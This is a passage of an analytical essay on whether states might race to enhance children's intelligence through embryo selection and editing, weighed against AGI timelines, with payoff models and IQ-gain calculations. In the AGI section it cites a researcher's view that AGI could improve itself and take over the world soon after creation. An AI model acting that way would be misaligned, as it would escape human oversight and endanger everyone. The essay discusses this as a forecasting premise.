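Metzl has long been skeptical of such restraint. When the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, China, India, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and several other scientifically ambitious countries voted against it. He concluded that the countries with the most to gain from a science would resist limits on it. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, which is evidence against his conclusion.

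The American prohibition rests on a rider of roughly 100 words that Congress attaches to spending bills every year. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos, and Congress could end the prohibition by leaving the rider out. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics already suggests it may be time to reconsider the ban. Most of these laws also concern editing, and American clinics can legally select embryos by polygenic score, so a competition in selection could begin without any country repealing a ban on editing.

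Public opinion would restrain governments less than some surveys suggest. EPPC, a conservative American think tank, reported in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) that four in five voters had at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,467 Americans in two ways. Participants who were asked which tests they would want favored tests for conditions such as heart disease over tests for traits such as low intelligence, though more than half also supported testing for traits. Another group saw test results for pairs of embryos and had to choose between them. They avoided a raised chance of low IQ almost as often as a raised chance of heart disease. A sample of 623 Chinese adults behaved similarly.

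These were hypothetical choices with simplified predictions. The Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026) points out that the wording may also have mattered, because participants were avoiding low IQ, while earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ. Even so, people who say they dislike the idea may use the information once a clinic gives it to them.

Singapore is one example of how voters react when a government acts on such ideas. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew believed that intelligence was mostly inherited, and in 1983 he warned that educated women were having too few children. Under the Graduate Mothers' Scheme of 1984, the children of university-educated women with three or more children got priority for primary school admission. The government also offered S$10,000 to poor, less-educated women who agreed to sterilization after one or two children. Many people were angry, including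 graduate mothers the scheme was supposed to please. In the December 1984 election, the ruling party's share of the vote fell from 78% to 65%, though other grievances contributed. The government withdrew the school priority in 1985.

No rival state was trying to breed a cleverer population at the time. Lee was worried about a small country whose main resource was its people, so the episode shows that a government can want a more intelligent population without being in a race. It also shows how unpopular even mild favoritism could be, in a country where one party had held power since 1959. But Singaporeans were reacting to a policy that ranked mothers by education, and a free clinic open to every couple might have been much more popular.

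Rivalry drove East Germany to alter its athletes' bodies. Its leaders wanted Olympic medals to prove that socialism was superior, above all to West Germany's system, and in 1974 they approved a secret doping program called State Plan Theme 14.25. Doctors and coaches gave anabolic steroids to perhaps 10,000 athletes. Many were teenagers, and coaches often told them that the pills were vitamins. At the 1976 Summer Olympics, East Germany, with about 17 million people, won 40 gold medals, six more than the United States.

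The harm to athletes emerged later. Women's voices deepened permanently, and former athletes reported liver damage, heart disease and miscarriages. The full extent of the program became public only after the East German state collapsed and researchers recovered its files. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted Manfred Ewald, the former head of East German sport, and gave him a suspended sentence. West Germany had also funded research into performance-enhancing drugs, but it ran nothing as systematic.

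The East German program combined the dangers that Metzl and Drexel describe, including secrecy, coercion and harm to children. But it produced results within months and involved a small group whom the state already controlled through its sports schools. Enhancing embryos would take two decades to produce results. A government that values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's would count a benefit 25 years away at about 30% of its size. In the first payoff table, that would cut $b + r$ from 5 to about 1.5, well below the cost of 4 if the government bears it at the start, so neither state would race. A ruling party that expects to hold power for generations might discount the future less, and frightened officials might not discount it at all.

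### Leaving the choice to parents

Benson-Tilsen's principle of genomic liberty would address the danger of coercion by taking the decision away from governments. He welcomes the widespread horror of eugenics because it makes people unwilling to let states control reproduction. He thinks few uses of the technology are abhorrent enough to justify preventing them by force, which would rule out the last resort on Metzl's list. Parental choice should also limit the damage from errors, since a whole cohort would be less likely to share the same flaw if parents used different clinics and methods.

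A legal right protects people only if the government respects it, and governments tend to respect rights less when they feel threatened. Parents might also feel compelled to enhance their children without any order from the state. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects the typical user to be a reluctant parent who gives in because others have done it. The payoff table also stays the same whether governments or parents make the choice. If millions of parents in one country freely enhanced their children, its rivals would still see it pulling ahead.

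Genomic liberty could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, even if rich countries used it to narrow the gap between their own citizens. At $25,000 per embryo, the top of Benson-Tilsen's price range, the United States could pay for each of its roughly 3.6 million annual births for about $90 billion, or 0.3% of its economic output. Ethiopia, with around four million births, would need about $100 billion, nearly its entire annual economic output. One critic of the principle fears that a widening gap would feed nationalism and resentment just when countries need to cooperate on AI, and that rich governments would be tempted to restrict exports of the technology as they have done with advanced chips. Metzl expected some poorer countries to loosen their safety rules in order to catch up.

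Benson-Tilsen admits he has thought mainly about inequality within countries. He hopes the United States will develop the technology first and share it, and he thinks an embargo would work much less well than it does for chips, because most of the research takes place in public universities in several countries. Published research would help a poor country, but the country would still need embryologists, laboratories and money. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in 1996 and its scientific basis was public, but at the end of 2003 only about 2% of the people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. People with HIV who survived the delay could start treatment late, but a child conceived before the clinics opened could never receive embryo selection or editing.

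## The case that AI will arrive first and make it irrelevant

People with hopes or fears about an enhancement race assume that human intelligence will still matter to a country's strength when the enhanced children grow up. That would take about twenty years, and AGI may arrive sooner. If machines could do all intellectual work for less than a graduate's salary by the time the children grew up, their country would have gained very little over its rivals by enhancing them.

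### The biological timetable

Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to control than AI, but would also come much later. Producing them in large numbers would take laboratory-made eggs and sperm, artificial wombs, cheap and reliable DNA sequencing for embryos, much better data on which genetic variants matter, and a way to make many accurate DNA edits at once. Millidge considers none of these ready at scale, and knows of no laboratory that has grown an animal from fertilization to birth in an artificial womb.

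Millidge therefore allows 15 to 30 years before anyone could use the whole package at scale. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up. Most historical geniuses, even the prodigies, began making major contributions in their twenties, and Millidge doubts that better genes would bring this forward by more than a few years. The adults would also need time to make discoveries. Millidge expects the whole process to take at least 40 to 50 years at full speed, which puts the results around 2065 to 2075.

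Extra money would mostly pay for more children rather than produce them sooner. Millidge guesses that each child would cost $100,000, about the price of IVF and surrogacy today. At that price, a trillion dollars, roughly the scale of spending on AI data centers, would pay for 10 million children. A government could perhaps shorten the first 15 to 30 years by hiring more scientists, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

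A government willing to accept the small gain from embryo selection could start now, but a child born in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047.

Millidge also argues that biology might lose even if AI progress were slow. To control enhanced people as closely as developers control AI, scientists would need to read and edit brains. If they understood brains that well, they could reproduce how brains work in software and have AGI without waiting for enhanced children to grow up. This argument applies only if a society insists on such control before enhancing people, which a government in a hurry would not do.

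### How soon AGI might come

AI developers are aiming for much earlier dates. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

That date is a company's ambition, and an automated AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI. But OpenAI has also measured its progress. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than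 at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%). People still decide which questions to pursue, and OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these figures might suggest.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders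 therefore can't check how large the acceleration is, although OpenAI's figures also suggest that research is speeding up.

Such evidence has quickly changed some forecasts. Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous problems in mathematics.

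Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research rarely requires either. A company can measure whether a new recipe trains a better model, so a machine that tries and combines thousands of ideas will find some that work. This is a good answer for AI research but a weaker one for "every field", because nobody can quickly test a foreign policy or a treatment for a disease that progresses slowly.

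Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious and puts the median date for full automation at 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could improve itself fast enough, with a fixed stock of chips and data, to make roughly ten years of progress in six months. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague expected AGI to take another three decades.

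Millidge's forecast for AI is nearer Patel's. In a September 2026 conversation, published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge thought that if superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2036, the most likely technical reason would be that AI excelled at every test but still failed at real work, which Millidge considered improbable. Asked when AI would surpass the top human experts in all cognitive work, Millidge agreed with an estimate of about five years, according to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of the conversation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave three to four years, and Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, gave five to ten.

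Some researchers plan for slower progress. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the "long timelines" scenario has AI research fully automated by the end of 2045, when a child born in 2027 would just be finishing school.

| Forecast or target | Date | Age of a child born in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 0 or 1 |
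| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 3 |
| Millidge: AI surpasses the top experts | about 2031 | 4 |
| Erdil: median for full automation | 2040 | 13 |
| Forethought's scenario for long timelines | end of 2045 | 18 |

These dates refer to somewhat different achievements. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves an even chance that it comes later. But 2040 is also the earliest year in which Millidge expects the strong biological methods to be ready for use at scale, so the first strongly enhanced children might not yet have been born by then. The child in the table has at best a small advantage from embryo selection.

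The remaining years of childhood would also matter more once AI could replace researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the world should then expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. At that rate, a child who was 13 at the start would turn 20 after about seventy years' worth of progress, which might have made the skills they learned at school useless.

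### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Benson-Tilsen concedes in his *FAQ* (2026) on the objection that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He wants enhanced adults because they might prevent such a takeover, and he is not concerned with competition between states. He still thinks the objection has led people to put far too little money and talent into enhancement.

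He doubts that anyone should be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. In his view, today's models got most of their ability by learning from what people had already written, and they remain well behind people at learning from few examples and producing good new concepts. Their rapid progress therefore doesn't show that developers have found what a general intelligence needs. He also doesn't expect AI that writes code to speed up the most important research much, because coding was never what held it back.

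The mathematical results count against part of this, since a model can't copy a solution that nobody had found. One reader replied that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at set tasks, can teach skills that the people who wrote the tasks lack. But the reader thought AI that built its successors this way might improve slowly for many years, because each new skill would require a new model. So Benson-Tilsen could be wrong about what current models can do and still be right to distrust confident dates.

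He also argues that enhancement is neglected, asking whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th to work on AI regulation or the third to work on accelerating human enhancement. That argument makes sense for a donor or a young scientist deciding where one more person would do the most good. It is less useful to a government in a race, which needs an advantage before its rivals get one and gains nothing from choosing a neglected subject.

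He also argues that a credible plan for prosperity through smarter people could weaken the motive to build AGI, though he presumes the effect would be small. He thinks switching to methods that work on adults would not obviously save time, because nobody yet knows how to make an adult much smarter.

Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that it makes sense to prepare for the futures in which there is more time, because he thinks very little that anyone does now will help if AGI is five years away. Card players are similarly advised to play a losing hand as though a card that could save it will come. He believes the alignment problem is far too hard for present-day people to solve in 15 years, so a pause in AI development without enhancement would eventually end with the problem unsolved. A reader who expected AGI sooner than he did still found the argument basically correct.

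### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen supports this with a calculation that uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't already. If the hazard rate is a constant $h$, the probability that AGI has not arrived after $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$.

Suppose that enhanced people would put an end to the danger from AGI in year 40 if work on enhancement sped up, and in year 50 if it did not. The faster program makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates, and the probability of that is

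$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

At 5% a year the benefit is $0.95^{40} - 0.95^{50}$, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year it is about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen calls 10% extremely aggressive, but it gives a median wait of almost seven years, longer than Patel or Millidge expects. Millidge's median of five years requires a rate of about 13%, which reduces the benefit to 0.3 points.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Benefit of finishing ten years sooner |
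|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 13% | 5.0 years | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 points |

The 5% rate fits Erdil's median of 2040 almost exactly. Moving from Erdil's forecast to Millidge's therefore makes the same biological program about 18 times less valuable. Even 0.3 percentage points could be worth a great deal to someone who thinks AGI would otherwise kill everyone, since 0.3% of eight billion people is 24 million.

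The calculation depends on the hazard rate staying constant, and few forecasters believe that it will. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows AI down. If ten years passed without superintelligence, a forecaster with that view would presumably conclude that current methods were missing something and lower the estimate.

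This possibility strengthens Benson-Tilsen's argument. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods are nearly sufficient. If they are, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, and if they are not, it has a 3% chance. The median wait is then about six years. Finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of finishing before AGI by about 3.9 percentage points, five times the gain under a constant rate with the same median. Nearly all of the 3.9 points come from the case in which current methods fall short. But the yearly chance could rise if AI keeps speeding up its own development as METR's findings suggest, and the gain would then shrink toward zero.

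The calculation also assumes that any AGI arriving between year 40 and year 50 would be a disaster, and that the enhanced people would certainly have prevented it. Benson-Tilsen used a fuller model in an earlier essay, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). In that model, enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for 20 years after the method exists, and then work through ten stages of inquiry that take two years each on average. At a 5% hazard rate, having the method ready in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 1.8 points. He adds that readers should reduce such figures to allow for the chance that the enhanced people fail and the chance that AGI would not have been disastrous. If both chances were 50%, the 5.2 points in the table would become 1.3.

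### What "irrelevant" would mean to a government

Benson-Tilsen counts a benefit to everyone, but a government in a race would care about how many years its enhanced citizens could give it an advantage over its rivals. Suppose that human work stops adding to national power when AGI arrives, and that a child born today would otherwise work from age 20 to 65. At a 5% annual hazard rate, the child has a 36% chance of turning 20 before AGI and can expect about six and a half years of useful work out of 45. At 10%, the chance is 12% and the expected working time is little more than a year. At 13%, the chance is 6% and the expected working time is about six months.

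The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a state weighs a benefit $b$ and a relative gain $r$ against a cost $c$, changes accordingly. If $p$ is the probability that the children grow up before AGI, and the state pays the full cost at the start, it should enhance only if

$$p\,(b + r) > c$$

With the invented values $b = 2$, $r = 3$ and $c = 4$, $p$ must be above 80%. Even a perfectly patient government would have to be very confident that AGI was more than two decades away. If the relative gain were much larger, say $r = 8$, a $p$ of just over 40% would be enough. Erdil's median implies a $p$ of about 28% for a benefit 25 years away, so a government that shared Erdil's view would still stay out of the race.

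That decision depends on what the government believes, which may be quite different from what AI researchers believe. A government whose advisers thought AI was overhyped would put $p$ close to 1 and face the original dilemma. It might rush embryo editing into its clinics, and a rival with equally skeptical advisers might follow. If AGI then arrived in 2040, the race would have had no effect on which country was stronger in 2050, but the children would still have to live with any errors the editing had made in their DNA.

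A government that expected AGI soon would have much less reason to respond to a rival's enhancement program. It could let the rival spend money on results that would come too late, and put its own money into AI. Its calculation would change if AI stalled or strict regulation held it back, the two conditions under which Millidge thinks biology would come next.

A government that was unsure about AI could fund the research now and delay the births. Work on laboratory-made eggs and the genetics of intelligence would be useful if AI fell short, and it would not require experimenting on any child. But in that case, each year of waiting would put the country another cohort behind any rival that had started immediately.

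## How long enhancement takes to change a nation's abilities

A country that falls one cohort behind loses only the ability that enhancement would have added to that cohort. Embryo selection is the only method clinics already sell, and its calculated effect is at most a few IQ points per selected child.

### What selection adds to one child

Suppose a couple has $n$ embryos, each of which would become a healthy baby if the clinic transferred it. The clinic scores them all and transfers the highest. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

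$$G = i_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

Here $i_n$ is how many standard deviations above average the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve tends to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in IQ among unrelated people that the score accounts for. The formula halves it because scores among embryos with the same parents have about half the variance of scores in the whole population. The true ratio of the variances is a little below half, since people tend to have children with partners of similar ability.

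If parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a genetic score that accounts for 10% of the variation in intelligence, the expected gain is $1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 5 IQ points. If the score accounts for 33%, the gain is about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives this as the ceiling for a perfect score built from the kind of variants that cheap DNA tests measure.

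The formula also assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, and for intelligence it usually doesn't. People who are genetically alike also tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances, as Live Science (2026) explained, and a score picks up some of the effects of those surroundings. Two embryos from one couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the score can't help a clinic choose between them. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that what matters is how much siblings vary and how accurate the score is within a family.

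Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, measured that accuracy by checking whether the fraternal twin with the higher score also did better on tests. Fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. Among adults, a score one standard deviation higher went with general ability 0.30 standard deviations higher between unrelated people, but only 0.15 higher between twins. For height the drop was much smaller, from 0.61 to 0.53. Social and economic status explained most of the gap for cognitive traits.

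If $\delta$ stands for the coefficient between siblings, the formula becomes

$$G = i_n \times 15 \times \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With ten embryos, the twin result gives about 2.4 points, half of what the first formula would predict from the same score.

A company with a commercial score has reported much better results. Its score accounted for 16.4% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test, with a coefficient of 0.36 between siblings and 0.41 between strangers. The test measures ability imprecisely, and after correcting for that, the company put the sibling coefficient at 0.46, which would mean a gain of about 7.4 points from choosing among ten embryos. The correction is sensible because selection would act on ability, not on noise in the test. But the company kept its method secret, so outsiders can't verify how much variation the score explains. One reviewer wanted the journal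 to reject the paper because of this secrecy.

| Possible births to choose from | $\delta$ = 0.15 (the twin result) | $\delta$ = 0.32 (10% of variation, no loss within families) | $\delta$ = 0.46 (the company's figure) | $\delta$ = 0.57 (33% of variation, no loss within families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 15.3 |
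| 500 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 18.5 |

Advertised figures can look larger than these. Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, choosing the highest would gain about half that, or 7 points, over an average embryo.

The table's left-hand column counts possible births because an embryo adds nothing unless it leads to a birth. *PEStimate*, a 2026 paper on predicting disease risk after embryo screening, calls the assumption that every transferred embryo leads to a birth "unrealistic". IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and some don't survive freezing, don't implant or end in miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modeled these losses for two groups of real patients. With the best genetic score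 available in 2016, the losses reduced the gain from choosing among ten embryos from about 3 IQ points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If today's gain of 5 points shrank in proportion, an ordinary patient would gain about one point.

Scores also predict less accurately outside the populations that supplied the data, which have mostly been European. The company's score kept about 66% of its effect among African American children and about 59% among East Asian Americans, although the second figure comes from only 136 children. A government in East Asia would probably have to build its own database of DNA and test results before it could expect the gains in the table.

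### From one child to a workforce

If a country persuaded 10% of its parents to use embryo selection from 2030, and each selected child gained 5 IQ points, the average of each birth cohort would rise by half a point. A 5-point gain is a generous assumption, given the losses just described.

Those children join a workforce made up mostly of people born before the program began. If people work from age 22 to 61, the workforce contains forty birth cohorts. In 2061, the ten cohorts born from 2030 to 2039 include selected children, which raises the average worker's IQ by $0.5 \times 10/40$, or 0.125 points. The gain doesn't reach the full half point until 2091. For comparison, average IQ scores in rich countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling, nutrition and health.

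Enhancement raises the number of very able people by a larger proportion than it raises the average. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of people score above 145 without enhancement. Among children whose average is 5 points higher, the share is about 0.383%, nearly three times as large. If these children make up a tenth of their cohort, it has about 18% more people above 145 than it would without enhancement.

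| Year | Cohorts with selected children, out of 40 | Rise in average IQ of workforce | Rise in workers above IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2052 | 1 | 0.01 points | 0.5% |
| 2061 | 10 | 0.125 points | 5% |
| 2071 | 20 | 0.25 points | 9% |
| 2091 | 40 | 0.5 points | 18% |

In the United States, an 18% rise would add roughly 900 such people to each cohort, on top of about 4,900. The 18% assumes that the selected children vary as much as everyone else. Selection narrows their spread slightly, which lowers the figure to about 15%. But if the tenth of families using selection would otherwise have had above-average children, with a mean of 105, the rise would be about 44%.

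A few hundred more brilliant people per cohort might change a country's fortunes, depending on what the country does with them. A government can also offer visas to very able foreign workers, who would arrive as adults.

Embryo selection requires IVF, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that IVF could ever exceed 10% of births in the United States, because the procedure is so unpleasant. But assisted reproduction already accounts for more than 10% of births in Spain, according to Vazquez (2026) in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*. Many of these patients are older women with few eggs, so reaching 10% of births would not mean that each patient had ten embryos to choose from. More than half of the Americans surveyed by Awad and colleagues supported testing embryos for traits, but few people need IVF, and those who support testing may not be willing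 to have weeks of hormone injections.

A government would also have to wait to learn whether its program worked. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, followed 10,000 white British children and found that scores predicted almost nothing in infancy and 12% of the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood. But the wait need not last two decades, because in the twin study by Lin and colleagues the sibling coefficient was already 0.12 at ages seven to ten, most of its adult value. A program that began in 2030 could get its first useful test results around 2037, after paying for seven cohorts. It would take much longer to find out whether higher scores had produced better engineers.

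### Laboratory-made eggs and repeated selection

Better scores and more users would raise these numbers only a few-fold. Much larger gains would require more embryos or repeated rounds of selection, and both depend on in vitro gametogenesis.

In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi showed that mouse skin cells could become eggs that produced healthy, fertile pups. Human cells have been much harder. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how the company turned blood cells into stem cells, then grew those into miniature ovaries that contained early egg cells. Conception has not yet grown the eggs to maturity, so they cannot be fertilized.

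Work on lab-grown sperm is further along. In May 2026 Paterna Biosciences (2026) announced that it had grown functional human sperm outside the body and used them to fertilize human eggs and form embryos. But *Have we reached the reproductive frontier of lab-grown sperm?* points out that the company reportedly started from sperm stem cells, not from reprogrammed ordinary cells. Its method may help infertile men, but it does little for selection, because sperm were never scarce and repeated selection would need a way to get sperm and eggs from an embryo's cells. A team at the University of Pennsylvania did start from reprogrammed human cells, which it combined with cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted into live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that some of the cells began the special division that produces sperm, but none matured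 fully.

Another team used a technique borrowed from cloning to move the DNA of human skin cells into donor eggs, and the chromosomes in the resulting eggs had paired at random. Paula Amato, a member of the team, expected clinical trials to be at least a decade away, according to Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*. Hayashi was more hopeful about his own route. BioNews' *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab* reports his 2025 estimate that viable laboratory-made human sperm were about seven years away. The law may add to the wait. Britain prohibits the use of laboratory-made eggs or sperm in treatment, and its fertility regulator, the HFEA, wants rules in place before the technology is ready.

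The gain would be limited even with an unlimited supply of eggs. In the table of gains, going from 10 possible births to 500 only doubles the gain, because each further point requires a rarer embryo. The clinic must also test every embryo, so at some stage testing one more would cost more than the likely gain is worth. The bigger effect might be that more people use the procedure, since a blood sample would replace the hormone injections and surgery.

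Iterated embryo selection would avoid the diminishing returns by starting each round from the best embryos of the last. Nine rounds of choosing the best of ten would add 45 points if each round added 5, but the gains would shrink as the useful variation ran out and as the embryos' DNA grew less like that of the people whose data had trained the score. Lin and colleagues found no sign that the score worked differently at the ends of its normal range, but nobody knows whether this holds three standard deviations further out. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the first batch would cost $1 million to $100 million and that development would take more than ten years, possibly several decades. At that price, laboratories could not run the process separately for each couple, so many parents would be raising children with little or no genetic connection to them.

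A program of this kind would not need many children. If 1% of a cohort gained 45 points each, the cohort's average would rise by 0.45 points, about the same as when 10% gained 5. But half of the enhanced children would score above 145, and the cohort would have nearly five times as many such people as before. In the United States, 36,000 enhanced births would produce about 18,000 of them. This is the strongest reason to doubt that enhancement must change a country gradually. Even so, a program that produced its first children in 2041, the early end of Millidge's range, would have no adults until the 2060s.

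### A trillion dollars' worth of children

Millidge estimates that a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million enhanced children, slightly more than the number of babies born in China in 2024. This suggests that money alone could make enhancement possible on a huge scale. The arithmetic is right, but the price of $100,000 a child is doubtful.

That is the price while surrogacy is rare. If each surrogate could carry one child every 18 months, 10 million births a year would require 15 million surrogates, about a third of all American women in their twenties and thirties. A program would run out of volunteers or have to pay them far more long before it reached that size. Millidge's plan avoids this by using artificial wombs, but nobody knows what one would cost.

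The estimate also leaves out the cost of raising and educating the children. A middle-income American family spends roughly $300,000 at today's prices to raise a child to 17, and public schooling costs about $200,000 more. If the state had to cover these costs too, each child would cost about $600,000, and the trillion dollars would pay for about 1.7 million children instead of 10 million.

But if ordinary parents had enhanced children in place of the children they would have had anyway, the state would pay nothing extra for their upbringing, and most mothers would carry their own babies. The main expense would then be IVF. At $30,000 a birth, a trillion dollars a year would cover about 33 million births, more than any country has in a year. A large country that wanted to enhance most of its children this way would find it much harder to get enough parents to take part than to fund the program.

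So $100,000 is too low for a state that created extra children and raised them itself, and too high for one that paid for willing couples. Millidge imagines enhanced adults reinvesting their earnings in producing more enhanced people, which would make the enhanced population grow exponentially. Generations would be at least two decades apart, so that growth would start slowly.

AI companies can spend sums like this because they hope to earn the money back within a few years. A trillion dollars spent on embryos would have to return about $2.7 trillion after 20 years to match an investment that earned 5% a year.

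### Enhancing adults

A treatment that worked on adults would remove the twenty-year delay. If it added 5 points to one worker in forty, or about four million people in the United States, it would raise the workforce's average by as much as the 10% selection program would by 2061.

Benson-Tilsen thinks such a treatment would probably take decades to develop without a very large investment, for reasons he gives in the *FAQ*. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with intelligence from the billions of people already alive, but a researcher who tries something new on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result. That result is hard to interpret because people improve at intelligence tests with practice. Animal experiments help little because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. Most of the remaining problems in reprogenetics, by contrast, concern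 cells, and scientists can work on those in animals and get results much faster.

The adult brain is also hard to enhance. The skull and the blood-brain barrier keep most treatments out. By adulthood the brain has pruned many of its connections, and the processes that help a developing brain absorb a small genetic change have stopped. Brain implants could also be slow to develop, since each tenfold increase in electrodes could take years and several increases might be necessary. Even a treatment that worked might take months or years to reach its full effect, as the person learned new ways of thinking.

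Demand is also higher for methods that work on embryos. Millions of families have used IVF, and parents, doctors and investors want better ways to prevent inherited disease. The same methods would work for intelligence, using a different list of genes. Drugs, implants and cell transplants for the brain have smaller markets and share less technology with one another.

He concedes, however, that he would probably leave his own work to join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults, if one existed. A race between states is the most likely way for such a project to start, so his argument is weakest for a government worried about a rival. Several of the obstacles he describes are shortages of money. A state wouldn't need a market, and it could test many approaches at once.

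The problem of the single volunteer would also largely disappear. In a trial with a control group, both groups benefit from practice, so the difference between them comes from the treatment. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.85, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. Thirty such trials would need only 2,400 volunteers, fewer than many armies could recruit in a week. Benson-Tilsen wants gains much larger than 5 points, but a government seeking an advantage could settle for smaller ones.

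Money can't substitute for a workable idea, though. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists had already split uranium atoms and measured the neutrons that came out, so they had good reason to think a chain reaction was possible. There is no comparable evidence for a way to raise adult intelligence. A government that ran thirty trials in parallel would quickly learn if none of the treatments worked, but finding thirty more candidates might take years of basic research. Adult enhancement therefore looks unlikely to arrive before strong embryo methods, though a rich government could make that less certain than Benson-Tilsen suggests.

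### Who pays and who benefits

A leader who starts an enhancement program using embryo methods will almost certainly be out of office before it produces results. If an American president started one in 2030, the first children would become adults under the president elected in 2048. China's leader, Xi Jinping, would be 98 when those children turned 21 in 2051.

The costs would start at once. Paying $30,000 for each IVF birth in 10% of American families would cost about $11 billion a year, or about $227 billion by the time the first children turned 21. The United States could afford that, but hospitals and schools would compete for the same money and could show results before the next election. Scandals would also come early. A single child harmed, or a leaked plan to favor some mothers over others, could end a leader's career, as Singapore's quick retreat from its graduate mothers' policy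 suggests.

A reader of the *FAQ* suggested that couples might also postpone having children, either to get a better version of the technology or for fear that children born a few years later would outcompete theirs. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would last only while the methods were improving rapidly, and that most people want children for reasons that have little to do with enhancement. Even a few years of postponement would be unwelcome to a government already worried about falling birth rates.

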